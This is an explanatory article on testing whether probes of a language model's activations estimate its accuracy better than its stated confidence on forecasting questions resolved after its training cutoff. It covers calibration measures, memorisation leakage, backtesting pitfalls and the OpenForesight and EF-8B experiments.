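# Testing a Language Model's Internal and Stated Confidence on Questions Resolved After Its Training

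## Confidence readouts and the need for answers the model has not seen

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its wrong answers often read as smoothly as its right ones, so researchers look for ways to estimate how likely an answer is to be correct. The model can write a probability next to its answer, which is called its stated confidence. An outsider can also estimate the probability from the model's activations, the values its layers compute while it processes the text. This estimate is called an internal readout. Either number can mislead, but researchers can check it directly by comparing it with how the answers turned out. The comparison is most informative for questions whose answers nobody knew when the developers collected the training text.

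One question in OpenForesight, a public collection of forecasting questions, is where the first court hearing will take place for a rapper who faces a terror charge. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the full prompt, which specifies that he belongs to an Irish rap group and that official court documents or venue listings will settle the question by 18 June 2025. The model must give the court's official name and a probability between 0 and 1 that this name is right. The question resolved to Westminster Magistrates' Court, meaning that it received this definite answer under criteria fixed in advance. Suppose that a model names this court and writes 0.8 next to it.

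### Stated confidence

The model generates the 0.8 as text, like the rest of its response. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the usual order, in which the model produces its reasoning, then its answer, then a number that depends on both. The OpenForesight prompt also specifies a penalty. At 0.8, the penalty is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 points for a correct answer and 1 + 0.8² = 1.64 points for a wrong one. But unless training has rewarded accurate numbers, nothing in this procedure makes the 0.8 match how often the model is right on similar questions.

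A model's stated confidence also depends a good deal on how it is requested. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) for their confidence in three formats: a whole number from 0 to 100, a choice among five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. In the third format, a correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two and a pass scored zero. If the formats measured the same quantity, they would rank the questions in much the same order, but the rank correlations between pairs of formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. In the numeric format, 13,121 of 15,000 responses claimed a confidence of 90 or more. In 26.8% of those cases, the model passed when it had the option, although passing makes sense under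 that scoring only if the chance of being right is below two thirds. Larger models may be more consistent.

### Activations and probes

Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word) in the text. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these activations without changing the model.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use about the plainest recipe there is. They give a model thousands of trivia questions and record the activations at the last token of each question, before the model has produced any of its answer. They let it answer, and they mark each answer right or wrong. Then they average the activations over the questions that it got right, average them again over those that it got wrong, and take the difference, $w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$.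 A new question with activations $h$ receives the score

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)^{\top} w}{\lVert w \rVert},$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages. The score measures how far the new activations lie towards the "right" end of the line that joins them. As few as 160 labelled questions gave a robust direction.

Sarfati and colleagues, whose test set includes the court question, build probes that output a probability instead of such a score. They combine the activations across the prompt and the model's reasoning, compute a single number $z$, and convert it to $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the loss $-[y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)]$, where $y$ is 1 if the answer proved correct and 0 if it did not. The loss is large for confident errors, which pushes $p$ towards the actual frequency of correct answers.

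A model's activations may hold information that its text lacks. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) describes cases in which a probe of the activations could tell true statements from false ones even where the model's output was wrong. The paper cautions against reading this as concealed knowledge, since the probe and the output disagreed mostly where one of them was uncertain.

Suppose a probe reads 0.6 for the court question, where the model wrote 0.8. The answer was right, so 0.8 was closer. But one question is not enough to show which readout is more reliable, because a good forecaster expects four in ten of the answers they rate at 0.6 to be wrong.

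### Calibration and discrimination

Over many questions, a confidence readout can succeed or fail separately at calibration and discrimination. It is calibrated if its confidence matches how often the claims are true, so that claims held at 70% come true about 70% of the time. It discriminates well if it ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. Three standard measures cover these two properties. For each of $N$ answers, let $p_i$ be the confidence and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer was correct and 0 otherwise.

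Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $\text{acc}(b)$ the share of them that are correct and $\text{conf}(b)$ their mean confidence. The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared error of each answer:

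$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random incorrect one. Over all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs ranked correctly} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Lower is better for ECE and the Brier score.

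Suppose a model answers ten forecasting questions, including the court question. It states a confidence of 0.8 on five and gets three right, and it states 0.4 on the other five and gets one right. Accuracy is 0.6 in the first bin and 0.2 in the second, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.20. The squared errors add up to 2.40, which gives a Brier score of 0.24. The four correct and six incorrect answers form 24 pairs. Confidence ranks 12 of these correctly and ties on 10, and each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. Suppose also that a probe reads 0.6 wherever the model stated 0.8 and 0.2 wherever it stated 0.4, and that a third readout always gives 0.4, the overall share of correct answers.

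| Readout | First five / last five | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.8 / 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Probe | 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Constant | 0.4 / 0.4 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The constant readout is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answer to rely on. The stated numbers are too high throughout, but they help identify which answers to prefer. The two readouts have the same Brier score because it combines calibration with the ability to distinguish better answers from worse ones. A decomposition from weather forecasting, which Ghosh and colleagues apply to language models, separates these properties. It expresses the score as calibration error (here the squared gap, averaged over bins) minus resolution, plus a term for how unpredictable the questions are. Resolution measures how far accuracy in the bins spreads around the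 overall accuracy. In the example, the score is 0.04 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.24 for the stated numbers and 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 for the constant.

Real readouts show the same split. On 842 factual and mathematical questions where Ghosh and colleagues had every signal available, stated confidence had the lowest ECE, at 0.037, against 0.050 for an internal probe. It also had the lowest resolution, 0.032 against 0.052, and the worse Brier score. After rescaling, the stated numbers clustered near the models' overall accuracy of 28%, much like the constant readout in the table. The ECE figures themselves are soft: with 10 bins instead of 15, the probe's value falls from 0.050 to 0.034 and nearly closes the gap. (These probes learned to predict whether a model's repeated answers would agree with one another, a looser target than correctness.)

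Sarfati and colleagues found a different combination on forecasting questions. Their main probe and the model's stated confidence discriminated about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758, but the probe had less than half the calibration error, 0.044 against 0.093. They warn that a probe near chance trivially gets a low expected calibration error.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. With enough resolved questions, one can find that answers with a stated confidence of 0.8 are right 60% of the time, and relabel 0.8 as 0.6. Relabelling that preserves the order of the confidence values does not change AUROC, so it cannot fix a readout that ranks answers badly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) makes this point about its own measurements, in which stated confidence had AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75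 for confidence computed from the probabilities that the models assigned to their answer tokens.

### Answers the model has memorised

All these measures need questions with known answers. Trivia collections, examinations and archived forecasting questions are convenient sources, but they are old enough that their answers are usually in the training text too. A model that has read the news of June 2025 can answer the court question by repeating the name of the court with a confidence of 0.99, and its Brier score on that question will be nearly perfect. That score measures the model's memory of the report of the hearing, and is very little evidence of how it handles a matter that is still open. Nel (2025) makes this objection to older benchmarks in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, arguing that a model may look calibrated because it has memorised facts with suitable confidence.

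Such recall extends to economic data. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) reports an experiment by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, who asked a model for specific historical values of economic and financial variables. The model often reproduced them almost exactly, and neither masking the context nor telling it to respect a historical boundary prevented this. Asking a model to pretend that it is still May 2025 is therefore not enough. Recall does depend on the training cutoff, the date after which no text should have entered the training data. *MemTrial* (2026) gave several models only a date and asked for the returns of major asset classes. Every model recalled outcomes from before its cutoff but hardly any from after it.

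This is the reason to use post-cutoff questions, whose answers became known only after the model's training cutoff. Nel, for instance, tested five models only on prediction-market questions that resolved after the latest of their cutoffs. A model could still have seen the answers if its cutoff date is wrong, and the only source for that date is usually the developer's announcement.

### Familiar subjects and common opinions

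Memorisation also undermines internal readouts because a probe learns from labelled examples. If the model got most of its correct answers by recall, then recall strongly predicts correctness in those examples, and the probe may learn to detect recall instead of correctness.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, had LLaMA-3-8B complete 12,293 factual sentences and divided its errors by cause. A model may give Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago, a city strongly associated with him, or give an obscure person's birthplace as a city with no connection to the name. The researchers classified an error as based on association if the output changed greatly when they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name. Probes separated correct answers from unconnected errors with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93, but from errors based on association with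 AUROCs of only 0.58 to 0.69.

This evidence suggests that the activations mostly reflect that the model has a lot of information about Obama. The conclusion is weakened somewhat because the sorting procedure selects errors that resemble recall, so some overlap with correct answers follows from the definition, though the researchers found the same overlap by other methods. Also, 0.69 is still above chance. It is more worrying that 84% of the errors were of the unconnected kind, because on such a test set a detector of familiarity will appear to detect correctness.

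Two other studies support this. In a test on birth years by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, the highest-scoring correct answers were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and they concede that their signal "is not a memorisation-free notion of correctness". Ghosh and colleagues compared their probes with a classifier that saw only the words of the question. In nine of eleven combinations of model and factual question set, the probe did no better than the word-only classifier at the first layer where the probe worked at all. Probes at deeper layers did beat the classifier, although choosing the best of 21 depths inflates their results.

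However, the direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues learned from trivia also worked on questions about which country a city is in. On Llama 3.3 70B, it reached an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.69 for stated confidence and 0.67 for a classifier built on the question text. A direction that captured only the style of trivia questions would not transfer this well. But on grade-school mathematics problems, its AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.60 for all six models. Forecasting questions resemble those problems in at least one respect, since the model has to work out the answer rather than recall it.

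Common opinion is a related confounder. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on simple true and false statements, and acknowledge that such uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Their truth probes were detecting something besides plausibility, because probes they trained to detect merely probable text did worse than chance on statements where probability and truth diverge. But testing on more settled facts would not show whether a probe tracks truth or consensus, because the two coincide on those facts.

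On questions resolved after a model's training cutoff, the familiar answer can turn out to be wrong. A model that has read about earlier terrorism cases in London may well favour Westminster Magistrates' Court because of those cases, and a probe may detect that preference. The preference reflects legitimate knowledge, and it happened to give the right answer here. Had the hearing gone to another court, the same preference would have counted against both the internal and stated confidence readouts. Over many such questions, a readout that tracks only familiarity gets credit as often as the familiar answer is correct, which can be often enough to make an uninformed readout look good.

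### Where AI systems do research

This problem arises in practice wherever AI systems produce research claims. The experiments of Sarfati and colleagues are an example. Silico, an AI agent platform from Goodfire, ran them autonomously with human feedback, and the researchers then reviewed and edited the designs, findings and scripts. Such claims often can't be checked against a known answer when they are made, because nobody would run the experiment if the result were already known. People must still decide which claims to build on and which to check first. A confidence readout could help them decide, but a good record on trivia is weak grounds for trusting it on a result nobody has confirmed.

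## How the test works and what its result can mean

### From a frozen model to scored answers

The test starts with a model whose weights are fixed, because developers sometimes update a model without renaming it. An evaluator who missed such an update could compare the stated confidence of one version with the activations of another. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) measures only written probabilities, but it shows the care required. Its data release includes an identifier for each checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), the prompt templates, the software versions and a hash of the generated text, so that any later change to the text can be detected. Every question falls at least 31 days after the model's training cutoff. The cutoffs for the Llama models are reported only by month, so the 31 days are counted from the last day of the month.

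The evaluator then chooses questions and decides how each will be resolved. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, define a forecasting query by its target, its resolution rule and its resolution date, which must fall after the forecast is made. One question in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) is whether the Trump administration will officially announce a suspension or end of the 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March 2026. The model is given news up to 15 January. A separate resolver, without access to the forecast, determines the outcome from later news. Open-ended questions also need a rule for matching answers, so that "the FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" are treated as the same answer. Sarfati and colleagues used a second language model to match answers. Any mistakes it makes affect both the probe's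 training labels and the final scores.

For each rollout (one sampled response), the evaluator records the answer, the stated confidence and the activations. All three must come from the same rollout, because another sample may contain a different answer. The probe's position in the text also matters, because a probe that reads activations from after the point where the model wrote 0.8 may simply decode that number. For two of their models, Sarfati and colleagues cut the text off before the final answer, which prevents this unless the model has already drafted its number.

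A probe needs three separate sets of resolved questions, one for training, one for choosing its layer and design, and one for testing. The safest way to divide them is by date. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) trained a forecasting calibrator on 7,824 questions that resolved before April 2025, made their design choices on 1,917 that resolved between April and July, and tested it on 1,614 that resolved from August 2025 to January 2026. A random split would let later events into the training labels, which could give away the answers to earlier test questions, just as someone who knows who won an election can make a very good guess about who won the primaries.

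Once the outcomes are known, the evaluator scores the model's internal and stated confidence on the same rollouts. Otherwise, one measure could look better because its questions were easier.

### Waiting for outcomes or using known ones

In a prospective test, the evaluator records everything before the outcomes are known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls this the gold standard, but it can take months or years. Most researchers therefore run backtests, in which the model answers as of an earlier date and the evaluator already knows the outcomes. The court question in the first section had resolved about a year before Sarfati and colleagues published their results.

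The choice of questions can give away answers in a backtest, because some questions can resolve early to only one answer. For example, a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 could resolve to "no" by 2025 but not to "yes", since she would have turned 100 in 2026. If a backtest run in 2025 includes this question, the answer must be "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published benchmark had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% in another were trivial for anyone who knew when they had resolved. They recommend keeping only questions for which the evaluator could already have verified every possible answer.

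Backtests can also favour the probe over stated confidence. Paleka and colleagues report that even weak classifiers reached accuracies above 80% on a set of yes/no questions that researchers generated retrospectively from news articles. A probe is also a classifier, trained on questions from the same source, so it can learn shortcuts introduced by the generation process. The model's stated confidence doesn't have this advantage unless the developers trained the model on those questions.

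A prospective test rules this out only if the evaluator also fixes the probe in advance, including its layer and weights. Saving the activations is less urgent, because anyone can recompute them later from the saved text if the model's weights are open. If the model is closed, only the developer can test its internal confidence.

### Three kinds of internal readout

Researchers use the term "internal readout" for at least three methods, which differ mainly in their training labels. The labels also determine what each method's numbers mean.

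| Readout | Training labels | Meaning of 0.7, if the readout works |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness probe | Whether the model's own answers proved right | This answer has a 70% chance of being right |
| Event probe | Whether the events happened | This event has a 70% chance of happening |
| Truth probe | Whether settled statements are true | This statement looks more like the true ones than the false ones |

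On a yes/no question, the first two are easy to convert into a probability of the event. If the model answers "no" to the tariff question and a correctness probe gives 0.7, the implied probability of the announcement is 0.3. An open-ended question, such as the court's name, has no single event whose probability can be estimated until someone proposes an answer.

Sarfati and colleagues tested the correctness probe directly on forecasting questions. The probe's labels take a lot of work to produce because they depend on one particular model's answers, so each new model requires new rollouts and marking.

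Event labels are the same for every model, but they make the result harder to interpret. *Not One Belief* (2026), which follows a probe through several turns of conversation, repeats a standard warning that a probe can learn the task itself instead of revealing what the activations encode. A probe trained on event outcomes is a small forecaster that takes activations as its input. It could do well because the activations describe the question in detail, even if the model never arrived at a probability. Dai and colleagues' calibrator is similar to an event probe, but it reads the hidden state of a separate one-billion-parameter language model. That model receives the question and another model's forecast, and it learns from outcomes and human forecasts. The calibrator doesn't use the activations of the model that wrote the forecast, so its results don't show what those activations contain.

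Labels are easiest to get for truth probes, because settled facts are plentiful. These probes also detect a real property of trained models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that four kinds of probe separated true from false statements perfectly on a trained Llama model but scored AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.58 on the same architecture with random weights. However, the case for applying truth probes to future events still rests on argument, and there are reasons to doubt it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) point out in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that a probe trained on true and false statements has to classify every new statement as one or the other, even when the model has no information about it. Rescaling the probe's score to between 0 and 1 does not make it a calibrated probability. A score of 0.5 might mean that the model is uncertain, or only that the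 probe cannot tell the two classes apart.

Their own probe has a third class, "neither". They tested it with statements containing invented names, such as that the city of Staakess is located in Marbate. *Does It Know?* adds a similar "uncertain" class to a probe that learns without labels. But an open forecasting question differs from a statement about an invented city because the model has relevant information. It has plenty about Westminster Magistrates' Court and terror charges, for example, and this favours one answer without settling it. A forecaster wants to know how strongly the information favours that answer, which a third class alone does not measure.

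Besides common opinion, truth probes may pick up the model's own belief, which can be wrong. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) proposes this as a reason the probes transfer poorly to a model's own answers. For an unresolved question, belief would be more useful to read, because no probe could find the truth.

### The best forecast the information allows

Without leakage, the weights cannot contain the outcome of a later event. Xu and colleagues build this into their definition of the task: a forecast is admissible only if it is a function of the information available when the forecaster makes it. Activations fall under the same limit. Let $I$ be everything the model has to work with, meaning its weights, its prompt and the text it has written so far. Let $q$ be the probability that its answer is right, given $I$. A readout $r$ depends only on $I$ too, so its expected squared error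 is

$$E\big[(r-Y)^2 \mid I\big] = (r-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the answer proves right and 0 if it does not. A better readout can shrink the first term to zero, at which point it equals the best forecast that the information allows. Nothing can shrink the second term. If $q$ is 0.7, the expected Brier score cannot fall below 0.21, however good the probe.

A trained probe adds a little information of its own because it has learned from the outcomes of other questions. For instance, it might have learned that answers to questions about court venues are usually right. Using those outcomes is legitimate if the other questions resolved before the forecast date, which is another reason to divide the questions by date. Some of a probe's advantage may therefore come from its training labels and not from anything in the model.

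Nobody observes $q$, and one outcome cannot refute a 70% forecast, so an evaluator can judge only groups of forecasts. Out of 100 independent answers at 70%, about 70 should be right, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.7 \times 0.3} \approx 4.6$. If only 50 were right, that would be strong evidence that 70% was too high.

The assumption that questions are independent matters because a large group of questions that depend on one event is closer to a single question than its size suggests. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 2023 who has to answer many questions about American politics in 2025. The forecaster could pick a winner of the 2024 presidential election and answer everything else as if that candidate had won. If the election odds are even, this strategy produces excellent scores half the time and terrible ones the other half.

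### Chance and missing knowledge

A forecast of 70% can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, for which no additional context or training data would allow a better prediction than 50%. The second is missing knowledge, which more data can reduce. If a court had already listed the rapper's hearing when someone asked the question, a model's uncertainty about the venue was missing knowledge. Uncertainty about a football match is mostly chance. Mathematics problems have no chance component, as Dai and colleagues note, so a perfect system would answer all of them with a confidence of 1.0, which even a perfect forecaster could not do for future events.

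A model's activations may carry information about whether its uncertainty comes from missing knowledge or from chance. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) studied this for single-token predictions in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*. The text "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one continuation, so uncertainty about the next token reflects missing knowledge. "Vänern is" can continue in many ways, so a model can be uncertain even if it knows the facts. To label thousands of such cases, they compared a small model with a larger one. Where the small model was uncertain and the larger one was confident, they counted the uncertainty as missing knowledge. Where both were uncertain, they treated it as approximately chance. They used Wikipedia articles created after the models' training cutoff, so that the larger model could not be confident simply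 because it had memorised the text.

The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one token. The entropies of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and the 65-billion-parameter version rise and fall together, so a probe could succeed just by detecting how uncertain the small model is. To prevent this, the researchers compared only tokens on which the small model's entropy was about the same. A linear probe on the small model then predicted whether the large one would be confident with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for the best cutoff on the small model's own entropy. The same probe, trained only on Wikipedia, reached 0.79 on code. These results somewhat overstate the probe's performance because the researchers left out borderline tokens. When they included those tokens, accuracy fell from the high 80s to about 75%.

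They also tried a method that needs no larger model. They placed one of the small model's own guesses in its prompt as a hint, reasoning that a model that lacks knowledge will copy the hint more readily. This gave AUROCs of about 0.7 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA but was close to chance on the Pythia family of models.

This method is hard to extend to forecasting. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that the larger model has gaps in its knowledge, which cause errors in the labels. On a post-cutoff question, a larger model with the same cutoff doesn't know the outcome either. It would be uncertain about the venue of the hearing even if a court had already listed it, and the method would classify that uncertainty as chance.

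Outcomes do not separate the two kinds of uncertainty either. Dai and colleagues represent an event's probability by a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The mean, $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, is the forecast, and the spread represents how unsure the forecaster is about that number. Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 0.6, but their standard deviations are about 0.07 and 0.20. Each event has only one outcome, and the training loss for a single outcome depends only on the mean, so both curves receive the same loss. A test that uses only outcomes can therefore check the 0.6, but it cannot determine how much of the remaining uncertainty more knowledge would remove. To learn the spread, the researchers also needed data on how much human forecasters disagreed. This spread predicted forecasting errors more reliably than stated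 confidence did.

### Recalibration

Recalibration means rescaling a confidence score to fit past outcomes. The usual methods work on log-odds, $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which stretch the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. Platt scaling fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and replaces each confidence $p$ with $p'$, where

$$\operatorname{logit}(p') = a + b \operatorname{logit}(p).$$

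Temperature scaling fits only $b$. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can fit any step function that never decreases. All of these methods need resolved questions separate from the test questions.

Recalibration matters for a fair comparison because a correctness probe is trained on outcomes, while raw stated confidence usually isn't adjusted to match them. The probe may therefore be better calibrated only because it was fitted to outcomes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compares two probes with four signals from the model's output. Before rescaling, one probe had the lowest ECE of the six. After Platt scaling, the output signals generally had lower ECEs than the probes, but the other probe still had the best Brier score, at 0.184 against 0.187 for the best output signal.

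Sarfati and colleagues included a recalibrated baseline in a side experiment on mathematics problems. For the model they had trained to state calibrated confidence, the rescaled stated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe (0.125 versus 0.143), although the probe still ranked answers better. Their forecasting comparison has no such baseline, so it doesn't show how much of the probe's calibration advantage would remain after a simple rescaling.

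An improvement in ranking, measured by AUROC, is better evidence than an improvement in calibration that a probe has found new information, because rescaling scores without changing their order can improve calibration but cannot change AUROC. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes beat stated confidence by 0.09 to 0.15 in AUROC on recall and logical reasoning tasks. But a probe may also add information when its AUROC is the same as that of stated confidence, because the two may be good at different questions. Combining them would then beat either one.

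### Testing for added information

A regression can test for this directly. Let $s$ be the stated confidence and $r$ the internal readout. The evaluator fits

$$\operatorname{logit} P(Y=1) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \operatorname{logit}(s) + \beta_2 \operatorname{logit}(r)$$

on one set of resolved questions, and fits it again without the last term. The shorter version is just Platt scaling of the stated confidence. The evaluator then compares how well the two versions predict outcomes on held-out questions. If the longer one does better, the internal readout contains information that the stated number lacks, even after recalibration. (Log-odds are infinite at 0 and 1, so stated values of exactly 0 or 1 need a small adjustment first.)

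A model might give 100 answers, each with a stated confidence of 80%, and get 70 right. One probe assigns 70% to every answer. Another assigns 90% to 50 of the answers, 45 of which are correct, and 50% to the other 50, 25 of which are correct.

| Readout | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 0.8 throughout | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Probe A, 0.7 throughout | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
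| Probe B, 0.9 or 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

Probe A only corrects the scale, which anyone with the past outcomes could do by replacing each 0.8 with 0.7. Adding it to the regression would change nothing. Probe B also averages 70%, but it separates answers to which the model gave the same number. Its improvement over Probe A, from 0.21 to 0.17, comes entirely from separating the two groups. In the regression, the average log loss (the loss used to train the probes in the first section) falls from 0.611 with stated confidence alone to 0.509 with Probe B included. For simplicity, these figures come from fitting and scoring the same 100 answers, but a real test would have to show the improvement on new answers.

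If a study reported only that a probe had reduced the ECE from 0.10 to zero, readers could not tell whether it was Probe A or Probe B.

The regression can also be misleading if the relation between stated confidence and accuracy is curved. Sarfati and colleagues found that their model's stated confidence was nearly calibrated below 0.5 but much too high above 0.5. A straight line in log-odds fits that pattern poorly, so a probe could improve the regression just by correcting for the curve, even if it added no information beyond the stated confidence. Recalibrating the stated confidence first with a more flexible method, such as isotonic regression, guards against this.

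*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) runs a regression of this type, but without a probe or future events. Its internal measure is a confidence score based on answer-token probabilities. The study separates the predictive power for correctness that this score and stated confidence share from what each adds alone. The token-based score supplied most of the unshared part. Stated confidence added some information of its own, but mainly for predicting whether the model would later stand by its answer or abstain.

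*Not One Belief* cites Miao and Ungar's finding that, in a model's activations, the direction a correctness probe reads is nearly perpendicular to the direction corresponding to stated confidence. This makes it plausible that the probe provides information that stated confidence lacks, but does not prove it, because readings along two perpendicular directions can still rise and fall together from question to question.

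*Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) tests the reverse, measuring how much stated confidence adds to another signal, a score based on the geometry of the model's reasoning. On one set of difficult multiple-choice questions, adding Claude's stated confidence raised the AUROC by 0.112. On medical questions, adding Gemini's stated confidence raised it by only 0.002, even though that confidence had an AUROC of 0.751 by itself.

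## Experiments that read probes on forecasting questions

Most of the direct evidence on internal readouts for future events comes from Sarfati and colleagues. They conclude that a forecasting model's activations contain a better estimate of its accuracy than its stated probability does, and they call its overconfidence "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". Their experiments show that probes can be better calibrated than stated confidence on forecasting questions, but it is less clear that the probes reveal any knowledge in the models.

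The authors work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, and at Eternis, which the investor F4 Fund describes as a developer of AI systems for forecasting and decision-making. Both companies benefit if probes improve forecasts, so independent replications would be valuable. *Forecasting Emerges from Auto-Regressive Pretraining* (2026) also applies a linear readout to a frozen model, but to extend series of numbers rather than to estimate whether an answer about an event is right.

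### Questions written from the news

The court question in the first section comes from OpenForesight, a dataset that Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. To build it, they started with about 248,000 articles that five news outlets published between June 2023 and April 2025. One language model wrote up to three questions about each article, with short answers taken directly from the text. Another model discarded any question that the article did not clearly settle.

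More than 40% of the questions selected this way gave away the answer in their wording. The researchers had the second model rewrite or reject those, then used a text search to remove any that still gave it away. When they trained a model on 30,000 unfiltered questions, it became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question. About 52,000 questions remained, 7% of the original number. About 65% of the answers are names of people or places.

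The 302 test questions come from five other outlets, so that a model cannot succeed just by learning the habits of the training sources. News outlets sometimes report an event late, which makes a question look more recent than it is. The researchers therefore used a model with web search to find the earliest date on which each question could have resolved. They kept only questions that resolved from May 2025 onwards and checked these by hand. In the final set, 94 questions resolved in May, 85 in June, 76 in July and 47 in August.

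Most prompts also contain passages from five news articles, all published at least a month before the question resolved. The court question has none because the search found no relevant articles.

### The forecaster and its probes

Eternis made Eternis-Forecaster 8B (EF-8B) by further training Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the OpenForesight training questions. The Qwen3 weights came out in April 2025, before any of the test questions resolved.

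Sarfati and colleagues first checked whether EF-8B's stated confidence changes when its answers to the same question differ. They took ten rollouts per question at each of ten sampling temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. Higher temperatures make a model's choice of words more random. The share of rollouts that gave a question's most common answer fell steadily, from 66% to 30%. But up to a temperature of 1.6, accuracy stayed near 37% and average stated confidence near 50%. The model was overconfident throughout, and it did not state lower confidence as its answers became less consistent.

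The researchers then trained probes to predict whether a rollout's answer would prove correct. A rollout has many tokens, so each probe must first combine their activations into a fixed number of values. The study compares three ways to do this. Let $x_i$ be the activations at token $i$ of $N$, and let $X$ be the matrix with one row per token. A mean probe takes the plain average, and an attention probe takes a weighted one:

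$$\phi_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \phi_{\text{attn}} = \sum_i a_i x_i, \quad a = \operatorname{softmax}(Xq).$$

Training adjusts the vector $q$, which determines how much weight each token receives. A covariance probe instead computes

$$\phi_{\text{cov}} = \frac{1}{N}(XL)^{\top}(XR),$$

where $L$ and $R$ are trained matrices that each reduce a token's activations to 64 values. Each entry of the result is the average product of two such values, so it shows whether they tend to be large at the same tokens. Suppose two features are each active at half of the tokens. Their averages would be the same whether they appear together or never overlap, but the covariance would differ.

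The researchers also varied the layer and the span of text that the probes read, using all 36 layers and seven spans. The shortest span ended just before the reasoning began, the longest ended with the last token of the reasoning, and the other five ended in between. That makes 756 combinations of layer, span and method. They trained each probe on one rollout per training question. The best was a covariance probe at layer 21 that read the full reasoning. Attention probes ranked answers about as well but were persistently overconfident.

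### Calibration and ranking on the test questions

Sarfati and colleagues compared this probe with EF-8B's stated confidence on 3,020 rollouts, ten for each of the 302 questions. They also used two sets of questions from Sky Sports and Al Jazeera, sources unlike the training outlets. They trained new probes for GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. The table gives the study's figures.

| Model and questions | ECE, probe | ECE, stated | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated |
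|---|---|---|---|---|
| EF-8B, main test set | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| EF-8B, Sky Sports | 0.064 | 0.089 | – | – |
| EF-8B, Al Jazeera | 0.140 | 0.178 | – | 0.587 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.768 | 0.669 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.783 | 0.691 |

The probe had the lower calibration error in every row. On the main test set, however, the researchers chose the best of the 756 combinations by its results on the test questions. Some of the probe's advantage may therefore be luck, and stated confidence had no comparable chance to benefit from it. The errors also depend on the prompts. When the prompts contained about half as much news text, the ECE of EF-8B's stated confidence was about 0.12 at similar temperatures, compared with 0.093 here. That difference is more than half the gap in calibration error between the probe and stated confidence.

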